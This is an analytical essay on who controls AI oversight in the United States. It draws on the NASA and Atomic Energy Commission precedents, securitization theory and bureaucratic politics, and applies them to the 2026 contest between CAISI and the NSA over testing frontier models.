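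President Eisenhower had earlier made the more important choice, which was to separate civilian from military space work and put a civilian agency in charge of the former. James Killian, his science adviser, had recommended this by mid-December 1957, though he thought Eisenhower had already reached that view by himself. Eisenhower disliked the growing power of the military and its contractors. His staff also argued that military needs would narrow the research, and that a civilian programme would persuade other countries of America's peaceful intentions.

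Kraemer, in *Organizing for Exploration*, offers a less obvious reason too, arguing that the administration wanted other countries to accept satellites passing over their territory, and that its policy of "peaceful uses of space" made a civilian agency almost certain. The United States was planning to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. If Kraemer is right, civilian control of the visible programme also served the intelligence services, so they had less reason to oppose it.

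Eisenhower approved the plan on 5 March 1958. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency*, he wanted scientific work in space to stay mainly civilian even if the military might later use the discoveries. The White House kept the Defense Department out of the drafting group, then gave it and nine other agencies less than a week to comment. Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, asked that the new agency have the same relationship with his department as NACA, which in practice meant a supporting role. The Bureau refused. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October.

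NACA supplied the new agency with people, laboratories and a good reputation, but little else. A committee of scientists and engineers ran NACA, which the Bureau thought too slow for a large and politically charged programme. NACA's leaders wanted to keep a board with real power and held out for several days over the final draft. They lost, and NASA got a single head who answered to the president. Eisenhower passed over NACA's director, Hugh Dryden, for that job and made him deputy. This history might give some encouragement to those who hope that CAISI could grow into a regulator in a crisis, but turning NACA into NASA took a new law and new leadership.

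NASA soon absorbed parts of the military programme, though the Army resisted for a while. Kraemer reports that more than 5,000 civilian employees, including von Braun's team, came from the Army's missile agency in Alabama. NASA's own workforce grew from about 8,000 in 1958 to 34,300 in 1965, with another 376,700 people working for its contractors. Its annual budget rose from about $500 million in 1960 to over $5 billion in 1965, mostly because President Kennedy had decided to send astronauts to the Moon. By then the agency had enough employees, suppliers and supporters in Congress to make transferring its work to the Pentagon extremely difficult, as increasing returns would predict.

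The security agencies kept much of the space work. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had set up in February 1958, took charge of military space projects. In the same month Eisenhower approved Corona, a secret reconnaissance satellite that the CIA and the Air Force developed together. The National Reconnaissance Office ran the spy satellites from 1961, but the government did not admit it existed until 1992. The Space Act exempted weapons, military operations and defence research from civilian control.

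NASA also had some ties to the military and intelligence agencies. Air Force and Navy officers held management posts there, and an Air Force general, Samuel Phillips, directed the Apollo programme. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, NASA falsely told reporters that one of its weather research aircraft was missing. But NASA's main work remained civilian, and its head did not report to the Pentagon.

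### Atomic energy: a civilian agency that made bombs

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. After the war, the War Department had a bill ready for managing the project's plants and laboratories. Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, who sat on the military committees of the House and Senate, introduced it in October 1945. The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission with broad powers and a full-time administrator. Serving officers could have held these posts, and anyone who broke the secrecy rules would have faced a long prison sentence.

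May's committee at first held only one day of hearings, hoping to pass the bill quickly. Many Manhattan Project scientists were alarmed and went to Washington to lobby against it. The Federation of American Scientists, which now proposes enlarging CAISI, grew out of that campaign. President Truman withdrew his support from the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that would create a full-time civilian commission.

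The May-Johnson bill was defeated, although by the reasoning of the previous section it should have won. It was ready first, a powerful department had written it, and the Army already held everything the law would govern. Its defeat shows that a prepared text helps but does not guarantee success, and that opponents can organise if they have a few months.

The military regained some influence over atomic energy in 1946. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that February made senators more worried about secrecy, and they amended McMahon's bill to add a Military Liaison Committee, which the AEC had to consult on the military uses of atomic energy. The committee could appeal the AEC's decisions to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take them to the president. The law also required a serving officer to head the AEC's division for military applications. Truman signed the McMahon Act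 on 1 August 1946, and the AEC took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

The five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) were civilians with legal custody of the country's atomic bombs. But they had inherited about 4,000 government workers, nearly 38,000 contractor employees and a network of plants that existed to make bombs. Their scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, concluded early on that the agency's main job was to supply weapons. The American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in mid-1947 to about 18,600 in 1960, and the AEC produced the nuclear components for all of them. Custody also gradually passed to the armed forces, which held most of the stockpile by about 1960.

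Civilian leadership did not give the AEC a veto over military policy either. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. Truman went ahead in January 1950, after advice from the secretaries of state and defense and the AEC's chairman. This is arguably how civilian control ought to work, since an elected president made the decision, but having a civilian agency did little to limit the weapons programme.

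### What a standing body added

| | Atomic energy | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Sputnik, October 1957 |
| Permanent civilian body at the time | None | NACA, about 8,000 staff |
| Time until the president signed a law | 12 months | 10 months |
| Time until the civilian agency took over | 17 months | 12 months |
| Where the military work went | Mostly inside the civilian agency | Mostly outside it |

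NACA probably made the transition faster, but only by a few months, and the armed forces were in charge while Congress deliberated. The Army launched the first American satellite in January 1958. In May, the elder Finan told senators that the only civilian space programme then authorised was a temporary one under ARPA. On the timescale of an AI crisis, then, the military ran the space programme even though a civilian body existed. Encouragingly, a few months of military control did not create enough increasing returns to prevent the transfer of ARPA's civilian projects.

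The bottom row of the table may explain more than NACA's existence does. After Sputnik the government split the work between civilian and military agencies, so generals who wanted satellites could get them from ARPA or the Air Force. In 1946 Congress gave the AEC a monopoly on making both nuclear fuel and nuclear weapons, so the military's demands went through it. A civilian agency with exclusive control of something the armed forces badly want may end up working for them. If so, those who want a civilian AI regulator might do better to let the Pentagon run its own military AI projects than to insist on putting everything under one civilian agency.

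### Inferring causes from two cases

Even if governments with a standing civilian agency kept civilian control more often, the agency might have had no effect, because a government that prefers civilian control is more likely both to build such an agency and to rely on it. Suppose that 50 of 100 governments prefer civilian control, and that 40 of them have built a civilian agency, compared with 10 of the other 50. In a crisis, governments that prefer civilian control choose it 90% of the time and the others choose it 20% of the time, whether or not they have an agency. Civilians would then keep control in 76% of the countries with an agency and 34% of those without one, a gap of 42 percentage points that the agencies did not cause.

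NACA is in one respect better evidence of path dependence than most agencies, because Congress founded it 42 years before Sputnik, so nobody built it to keep the space programme away from the Pentagon. But Eisenhower already wanted civilian control when he decided to use it.

Capoccia and Kelemen recommend counterfactuals that change as little as possible and use only options that people seriously considered at the time. If NACA had not existed, Eisenhower would still have wanted a civilian agency, and he could have used the AEC or waited for a new department. If NACA had existed but the president had agreed with Quarles, it would probably have ended up doing supporting research for the Pentagon. These are guesses, but together they suggest that the president's preference mattered more than NACA's existence.

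The two cases are also not independent. Congress had a staff study comparing the legislative problems of space and atomic energy, and a Senate aide recalled that the House wanted to copy the AEC, including a liaison committee to the Pentagon. The House got its committee, but it proved of little use and was later dropped. So NASA may differ from the AEC partly because officials had watched the AEC for eleven years. Capoccia and Kelemen warn about this kind of learning in comparisons of crises that happened at different times.

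Choosing famous agencies as examples creates a further bias, because it leaves out civilian bodies that lost the work. One was the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a wartime agency that was in place when the emergency began and ran American uranium research before the Army took over the atomic bomb project. It had excellent scientists and direct access to President Roosevelt, but it gave up control largely because it could not manage construction on the scale required. In 1942 its head, Vannevar Bush, therefore recommended that the Army build the plants, and by the following spring the Army had the research contracts too.

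The most informative case for premise 3 would be a leader who leaned towards the military but used a civilian agency because one already existed. Eisenhower was not such a leader. Truman comes a little closer, since he initially supported the War Department's bill, but scientists and senators changed his mind at a time when he had no civilian agency to use.

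## Securitization and desecuritization

After the spy scare of February 1946, American senators thought of atomic energy more as a secret that an enemy wanted, although the technology had not changed. Securitization theory tries to explain how shifts like this happen and what they allow governments to do.

### Security as a speech act

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that calling something a security issue is a speech act, an act performed by saying the words, like making a bet or naming a ship. An official who says that a development threatens national security is claiming a special right to use any means necessary to stop it.

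Wæver developed the idea of securitization with Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A securitizing actor, usually a political leader or senior official, makes a "securitizing move" by claiming that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing to be protected, such as a state. The move succeeds if an audience accepts the claim and tolerates steps it would normally reject. In an AI crisis, a president might tell congressional leaders that a stolen model endangers the country, and then take over a company's data centres without waiting for a court.

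Securitization is more likely to succeed when the speaker describes a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. It also helps if the speaker has some authority with the audience and if the threat resembles things that people already fear, such as tanks. An intelligence chief who warns of a foreign cyberattack meets these conditions more easily than a standards official who warns of an unreliable model.

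The 1998 book places public issues on a scale with three positions. Software flaws could occupy any of them:

| Position | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-politicised | The government leaves the issue alone and few people debate it | Software companies find and fix their own flaws |
| Politicised | The issue belongs to ordinary public policy, with debates, laws and budgets | A legislature requires companies to report serious flaws |
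| Securitized | Leaders present the issue as a threat to survival and set ordinary rules aside | A president bans a flaw-finding model by secret order |

Securitization theorists ask who called something a threat, who believed them and what happened next, whereas analysts doing ordinary threat assessment ask whether a danger is real and how large it is. People can accept a threat that does not exist. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) opens with the example of George W. Bush, who convinced most Americans that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction ready to use.

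The audience is the weakest part of the theory. Wæver's 1995 essay gives it almost no role, since he wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". The 1998 book requires an audience but is vague about who belongs to it and how to tell whether it has agreed. Balzacq and colleagues suggest looking for the audience that can empower a leader to act. They cite Paul Roe's study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair lacked the public's moral support, but Parliament's formal support was enough for him to act.

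This gives a more precise reason to prefer a regulator to a technical body. If only the regulator can lawfully order a model off the market, a president who wants that done must either persuade the regulator or bypass it. CAISI, a technical body, can contradict a president's account of a model, but no one needs its agreement to act.

### Security as routine

The Paris School, whose best-known members are Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, pays less attention to dramatic declarations. It studies the police officers, border guards and intelligence officers who manage threats for a living. These people share databases and ways of describing danger, and they claim to understand it better than outsiders do. Bigo argues that they have come to treat migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of one problem, so governments respond to all of these as security matters and neglect to see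 them in other terms, such as social inequality.

Balzacq found something similar in the European Union's information systems on internal and external security. As officials connected more databases, more people came to work within the same security outlook, and some began to think of themselves as security professionals. Tugba Basaran found that measures that look exceptional, such as the waiting zones governments create inside airports, are often based on ordinary laws.

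If the Paris School is right, security agencies could gain control of AI without an emergency or anyone declaring one. Officials might classify the threshold that determines which models need review. They would then have to restrict meetings to people with security clearances, and the easiest evaluators to hire would be those who already had them, many from the NSA. Each step would have a sensible justification. Leicht imagines security officials who never forbid a release but delay it by taking a little longer over the tests, first from Friday to Monday and then further.

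This possibility most weakens premise 5, that the regulator would keep its civilian purpose. If an agency borrowed staff from the NSA, as Rasser's would, it might already see AI as the NSA does by the time a crisis arrived. Leaders could then choose the civilian agency and get much the same decisions as they would from a security agency. Basaran's work suggests that putting AI under ordinary law would not be enough to prevent this.

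European law may already be moving in this direction. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* describes "more security in regulation", meaning that governments bring security concerns into rules they used to design for commercial purposes. Sander (2026) also finds dominant ideas about security in EU laws, including those on AI, but thinks each law contains footholds for people who want to resist those ideas.

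The two schools can both be right. In Leicht's account, a scare prompts officials to impose a harsh restriction, critics force them to soften it, and the softer version stays in force after the scare passes.

### How institutions talk about AI

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses twenty-five texts on AI in the United States from government bodies, technical experts and the press. It distinguishes the language of threat, which identifies an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, from the language of risk, which describes possible harms and calls for lasting precautions. The paper also labels passages by theme. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 20% of the labels concern regulation and under 2% concern militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that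 advised the president and Congress, about 3% concern regulation and about 11% concern militarization.

They conclude that an institution's structure and mandate influence how it describes AI. That would support the case for a civilian regulator, which would presumably talk about risks and how to manage them. But their evidence is weak. A report from the Congressional Research Service, a civilian body that briefs members of Congress, scored nearly 44% on militarization, far higher than the security commission's. The report was about AI and national security, so the topic may matter more than who is writing. They also point out that most of the threat-based texts came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Joe Biden's presidency, so the president's politics might explain the difference.

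Outside experts do not necessarily make the language calmer. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as threat language, with humanity as the referent object. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, also warned of catastrophe but asked for better governance rather than emergency powers.

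Many people who warn that AI could cause human extinction want international cooperation or civilian regulation. Their warnings can instead become a reason to beat China, because people are more loyal to their state than to humanity. Buzan and Wæver have suggested that this is because states have clear rivals.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reply that states sometimes protect everyone while pursuing their own security, as when countries gave up biological weapons for national reasons before negotiating a global ban. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its programme, which makes the example less encouraging.

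*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that leaders will find it easiest to securitize AI where the danger is abstract, because people have no direct experience that contradicts the leaders' claims. Anyone who uses a chatbot at work can judge an alarming claim about chatbots, but hardly anyone can judge one about a model that only cleared officials have seen. Classifying a model therefore makes it easier to securitize later.

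*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, the European Union and China increasingly describe AI as a threat in similar terms but govern it differently, and attributes this to their institutions. The three also differ in military power, party politics and the size of their AI industries, so the comparison cannot show how much a particular agency affects policy.

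### How issues leave security politics

Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary bargaining. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, Hansen (2012) identifies four forms, and institutions play a different part in each.

Wæver's original model was détente, the easing of tension in Cold War Europe. Hansen calls this form change through stabilisation, because the conflict continues but the parties recognise each other as legitimate and treat fewer contacts as attacks. By offering the communist governments more stability, West Germany left them fewer excuses to treat trade, travel and criticism as threats. The negotiations over the Helsinki Accords, signed in 1975, gave both sides a forum for arguing about what counted as interference. Wæver believes détente helped make the revolutions of 1989 possible, though he does not think it directly caused them.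 An AI equivalent might be a permanent channel for the United States and China to tell each other about accidents with models while remaining rivals.

Rearticulation goes further, because the parties resolve the grievance that made the issue seem dangerous. Denmark and the German states fought over their border region in 1848–50 and again in 1864. A referendum in 1920 settled the border, and both countries later adopted policies to protect the minorities on either side. Today the border is barely a political issue, let alone a military one. This is the best example here of ordinary law providing a lasting way to handle a dispute, though Germany agreed to the referendum after losing a world war.

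The European Union later pressed countries that wanted to join to settle their disputes over minorities peacefully, including disputes over Hungarians in neighbouring states, and this worked at least for a time. In early 2011, however, Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad, which Slovakia regarded as nationalist or even as a claim on its territory. Both countries had joined in 2004, so the EU could no longer use membership as an incentive. Its earlier success had depended on being able to withhold a benefit, which a purely advisory AI body could not do.

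In replacement, a new threat takes the place of the old one. Turkey's leaders, for example, came to see Syria and Iran as less threatening and northern Iraq as more so. The Danish-German case suggests that an old threat isn't always replaced, although some theorists think it must be because political communities need enemies. Institutions can make replacement easier, since a government can reuse the staff and databases it assembled for one threat to deal with the next. If Congress created an agency to prevent AI accidents, that agency could later focus on Chinese models without much reorganisation.

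An issue can also drop out of security politics because people stop talking about those affected, which Hansen calls silencing. Megan MacKenzie studied the programmes that helped former fighters return to civilian life after Sierra Leone's civil war. The organisers saw male fighters as a danger to the peace and gave them money and training. But they described women who had fought as abductees, camp followers or sex slaves, and so excluded them from much of this support. Similarly, if officials think of AI mainly as a cyberweapon, people harmed by fraud or faulty automated decisions may get little help.

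These studies show institutions settling disputes through ordinary law and, in the case of the EU databases, sustaining a sense of threat. There is much less evidence that a civilian expert body can move an issue out of security politics by contradicting the security agencies. One reason for doubt, according to Bigo and Huysmans, is that security professionals often bring academics and other experts into their networks and gain scientific credibility from them. However, Balzacq and colleagues note that researchers have concentrated on cases where securitization succeeded, so successful resistance may be more common than the literature suggests.

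Political leaders can also desecuritize an issue themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev was already trying to end the confrontation with the West when, in a 1987 speech in Murmansk, he proposed treating non-military questions in the Arctic as ordinary politics. As with Eisenhower and the space programme, the leader's preference seems to have mattered more than any existing agency.

### When securitization is justified

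Wæver generally prefers "less security, more politics". He worries that the language of security lets power holders take control of an issue and makes people look to the state to defend them from an enemy even when there isn't one, as with pollution, which is mostly unintentional. Many AI accidents would also be unintentional, whereas the theft of a model would have an obvious culprit. Wæver allows exceptions, such as Europe, where he thinks people were right to treat a return to their own violent past as a threat because this discouraged them from treating one another as threats.

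Roe is more willing to defend securitization. He argues that legislators can still examine measures that a government rushes through in the name of security. The expiry dates Congress added to the PATRIOT Act partly support this. Holm and Dreyer, in *Transformative securitization*, add that people can use a crisis to remake a political order as well as to defend it. Advocates who hope an AI scare will lead to a new civilian regulator are counting on something like this.

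Rita Floyd gives the most detailed account of when securitization is permissible, using principles that resemble those of just war theory. In her *Symposium introduction* to a discussion of her book, she focuses on measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable because of the harm they cause or risk. E-International Relations' *Interview* with her lists the main requirements. The government must have the right intention and a just cause, meaning a good reason to act and a referent object that deserves protection. The benefits must be proportionate to the harm, and the measures must have a suitable chance of success. Once the government acts, it should aim its response at the threat.

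Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, proved very good at finding flaws in existing software. Suppose a government wants to ban the release of all such models and put them under its security agencies. Criminals who used one to break into hospitals or power grids would endanger lives, so protecting those systems is a just cause. Protecting an American lead over China is a more doubtful cause, because it depends on how much that lead keeps people safe.

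The intention is harder to judge. The NSA helps fix software flaws, but it also uses unfixed ones to spy on foreign networks, so it would have mixed motives for controlling a model that finds such flaws.

Proportionality is also difficult, because a ban would keep the model from defenders as well as attackers. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), Anthropic and the Trump administration initially restricted access to Mythos, but experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would have them before long. A restriction would then delay attackers for only a limited time, but the delay would be worthwhile if defenders used it to repair important systems.

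Floyd's criteria could therefore justify holding back such a model for a few months while hospitals, power companies and software developers used it to fix flaws in their own systems. They would not justify indefinite secret control of every frontier model, because most uses of these models have nothing to do with breaking into computers.

In *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that a government has a duty to securitize only after a less harmful option has failed, but may do so earlier if exceptional measures offer the best chance of success. This is another argument for building a regulator early. If a regulator can already require testing or delay a release, a government can less often claim that exceptional measures are its best chance.

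### Voluntary testing as an exceptional measure

It is not obvious whether securitization theory covers the review scheme that President Trump's June 2026 executive order authorised. Companies voluntarily submit models to the government before release, and the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to qualify. Leicht reports that the government plans to classify those decisions.

The voluntary part looks like normal politics, since CAISI was already testing models by agreement with companies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard even compulsory reporting as normal politics, because governments require it of drug and aircraft manufacturers. They think a government would probably need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

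The secrecy is less ordinary, since drug companies work under published rules and can go to court if a regulator misapplies them. If the NSA's decisions are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it treats similar models alike or gradually brings more models under review.

Scholars also disagree about what successful securitization requires. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, reads the Copenhagen School as saying that it succeeds only when a government adopts extraordinary measures, and objects that many security policies are not extraordinary. A voluntary scheme would probably not meet that standard. But the 1998 book also has a looser standard, under which a threat claim needs only enough acceptance to allow emergency measures or other steps that were impossible before.

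The June scheme fits the looser standard well. Leicht thinks its main effect is to create "the option of intervention", because officials who see a model weeks before its release will realise they could stop it. Floyd's own test is whether a threat claim changes the behaviour of the person making it or of someone under that person's power. By that test the government has securitized frontier AI, since its officials now claim an early look at new models and companies have delayed releases when asked.

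Whether the measure is exceptional depends mostly on what happens to a company that refuses. The scheme is ordinary oversight, though unusually secretive, if the company can release its model and face only criticism, but it is effectively mandatory if officials would respond with an emergency order. Leicht thinks that no sane developer will simply release a frontier model now, after export controls took Anthropic's models off the market. If so, the government has gained much of the power of a licensing law without asking Congress for one, and it had to convince an audience of only a handful of companies.

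## Bureaucratic politics and the 2026 contest over American AI oversight

Before President Trump signed the June 2026 order, American agencies spent weeks arguing over which would test the most capable AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who would do it. Securitization theory helps explain why leaders treat a technology as a threat, but not which officials then get the work. Researchers on bureaucratic politics, the bargaining among agencies and officials with different interests, have studied the second question since the 1960s.

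### Allison's three models

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban missile crisis separately through three different models. In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy consulted a small group of advisers for six days and then announced a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

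Allison's rational actor model treats a government as if it were one person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best. On this account, Kennedy chose a blockade because it was firmer than a diplomatic protest and less dangerous than bombing, and because it left Khrushchev time to back down.

The organisational process model treats a government as a collection of large organisations that mostly do what they have practised. The Soviet deployment in Cuba was meant to be secret, but the crews laid out their missile sites just as they did at home and did not camouflage them, which helped American analysts recognise them. When Kennedy's advisers asked about bombing only the missiles, the Air Force proposed a much larger attack that drew on its existing plans. This model is the closest to premise 2, that leaders choose mostly among the agencies, plans and powers they already have.

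In the governmental politics model, a decision results from bargaining among officials who want different things and have unequal influence. During the Cuban missile crisis, the military chiefs wanted to bomb Cuba and then invade. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, argued for a blockade, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected to a surprise attack. The blockade won partly because the people the president trusted most came to support it. Allison also attributed a ten-day delay in photographing western Cuba to bargaining between the CIA and the Air Force over whose pilots should fly the plane.

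### What agencies want

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and the White House, developed the third model in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He argued that each organisation has an "essence", the work that its dominant group thinks it exists to do. For the Air Force, this was flying combat aircraft. Agencies fight hard for work that belongs to their essence and often neglect or refuse other work, even if it comes with funding. They also value autonomy, and many would accept a smaller budget for more control over how they spend it.

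Halperin paid more attention than Allison to what happens after a president decides. Officials who lost the argument can delay, interpret their instructions narrowly, or take the question back to the president when circumstances change. An agency formally assigned a task may therefore never do much of it.

Much of this fits the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials' opinions follow from their jobs. Rufus Miles, a manager at the Budget Bureau in the late 1940s, coined it after one of his examiners took a better job at an agency he had been criticising and soon began to defend it. The missile crisis supports the maxim only in part. The military chiefs' arguments fit it, but McNamara, who ran the Pentagon, opposed the chiefs.

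### Krasner, Bendor and Hammond

Stephen Krasner attacked the whole approach in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). The president appoints most of the people who do the bargaining, decides which of them to listen to, and can dismiss them. If they agree with him, it is often because he chose people who shared his values. Krasner thought agencies make policy on their own mainly when the president is not paying attention. His political objection was that voters cannot hold a president responsible for decisions they blame on the bureaucracy.

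In *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued that Allison's rational actor model was too simple, because rational leaders may have several goals and must guess what their opponents will do. They also denied that organisations with simple routines must behave simply or badly, since many simple rules together can produce complicated and quite intelligent behaviour. They criticised the governmental politics model for having so many elements that hardly anyone could derive a clear prediction from it, and for neglecting hierarchy, because a president and a cabinet secretary do not bargain as equals.

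The models can be hard to tell apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three officials want the government to have 14, 30 and 90 days to review a new AI model, and each prefers whichever proposal is closest to their own. If they vote on the proposals in pairs, 30 days beats each of the others two votes to one. A president who thought 30 days was best would produce the same result without any bargaining. To tell which happened, one has to know who objected, when, and whether the president changed course.

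### What wins a contest between agencies

Access to the president probably matters most, because the president can overrule everyone else. Secret information helps because other officials cannot easily dispute it. Staff and money let an agency accept a job that a rival would have to decline. Legal authority means other officials need the agency's cooperation. Speed matters because an agency that acts first gives the others something to react to.

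CAISI and the NSA had quite different advantages in the spring of 2026:

| Advantage | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the president | Indirect, through NIST and the Commerce Secretary | Indirect, through the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Secret information | Unreleased models that companies chose to share | Intelligence on foreign hacking |
| Staff | Few, but with respected AI researchers | Very many, including expert hackers |
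| Money | About $15 million for the year | A classified budget in the billions |
| Legal authority over AI companies | None | No general authority |
| Speed | Testing agreements already in force | A new testing process to build |

CAISI's best advantage was speed. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release. Despite this readiness, CAISI did not win the contest over AI oversight.

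### Mythos and the removal of CAISI's head

Anthropic unveiled the first version of Mythos, its flaw-finding model, in April 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the company previewed it for 150 important players in cyber defence before publishing it.

A government that was a single rational actor would have wanted its best model testers to study Mythos. Transformer reports that people in Washington regard CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in the government. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. In the same month, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to that company. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic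 a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose.

Krasner's argument explains the removal better than any contest between agencies. The White House chose who would take part, and there is no public sign that the NSA asked it to remove Burns. When officials let Burns start, they presumably already knew he had worked at Anthropic. This weakens the explanation a defender of the rational actor model could offer, that officials had reason to doubt whether he would judge Anthropic's models impartially.

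CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, also had a good claim to take part, since it helps companies protect critical infrastructure. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that it played a minor role. A CISA official joined early White House calls with technology companies but had little influence, and one source blamed a lack of resources and leadership. This is a clear example of organisational process, because CISA had lost many of its staff and so had little to offer the president.

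### How the draft order changed

In May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take it down because the White House was still working out its AI order (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). Nextgov/FCW's sources expected the order to give the NSA a key role, perhaps including classified tests of unreleased models.

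Trump planned to sign on 21 May but refused a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, he changed his mind after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

BGR found two notable differences, both in section 3, between the May draft and the order Trump signed on 2 June. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order allows up to 30. Sacks called the shorter limit "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

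The length of the review is the best example of governmental politics in this episode. It changed because Sacks, who had access to the president, objected at the last moment, and the final number lay between the rival proposals. Sacks had already stepped down as the president's AI adviser, which fits poorly with the maxim that where you stand depends on where you sit. But Trump could still have ignored him, and Trump's own explanation, that he was weighing security against the race with China, fits the rational actor model.

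The other difference was whom the agencies building the scheme had to consult at the Commerce Department. The draft named the director of NIST, while the signed version named the Commerce Secretary, "through" the director of NIST. This gave the secretary, Howard Lutnick, a formal place in the process, and a cabinet member is harder to ignore than the head of a standards agency. But the change did little for CAISI, because Lutnick could now decide how far to support his own experts' views.

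Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, because the two versions were practically the same. The NSA kept its role despite the delay and industry objections.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Pentagon) and CISA (acting for the Department of Homeland Security) responsible for the new scheme. It gave them 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for developers. It required them to consult several other bodies, including NIST, but did not mention CAISI.

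The NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other Pentagon officials, the head of CISA, the White House's National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. NIST, the civilian agency that had been testing frontier models, is not among those consulted. It can comment on the design of the scheme but has no guaranteed say in which models the scheme covers.

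Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners who get it next. Section 3 of the order ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The NSA director can put a model in the covered category but therefore cannot use the order to stop its release.

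Developers can't avoid the assessment itself. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA decides using a benchmark that companies can't see or contest.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the same official set the standard and judge who meets it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres with government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Checks by these centres would add technical independence, but the Pentagon would choose the centres, and they already depend on its contracts.

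The NSA's role fits the organisational process model. Officials wanted a secret measure of AI models' hacking ability, and the NSA already had skilled hackers and secure buildings where they could discuss classified work. Defining the problem as hacking therefore largely determined which agency officials chose. If they had worried mainly about models giving bad medical advice, the same reasoning would have led them to a different agency.

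The Treasury's role is harder to explain this way. The order also put it in charge of a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, although it had no history of testing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget. Access to the president may have got the Treasury this job, since staff and money evidently did not. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had taken up the danger that Mythos might pose to banks, as Miles would have expected of someone in his position. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that he persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to take the danger seriously.

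### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI could still test models and share the results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

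Some findings need to stay secret, but the officials imposed a general pause instead of removing the dangerous details from each report. The pause is easier to explain as governmental politics, because the officials running the new scheme had an interest in preventing anyone from comparing CAISI's published assessments with the administration's decisions. However, the instruction came from civilians in the White House, and the NSA's part in it, if any, is unknown.

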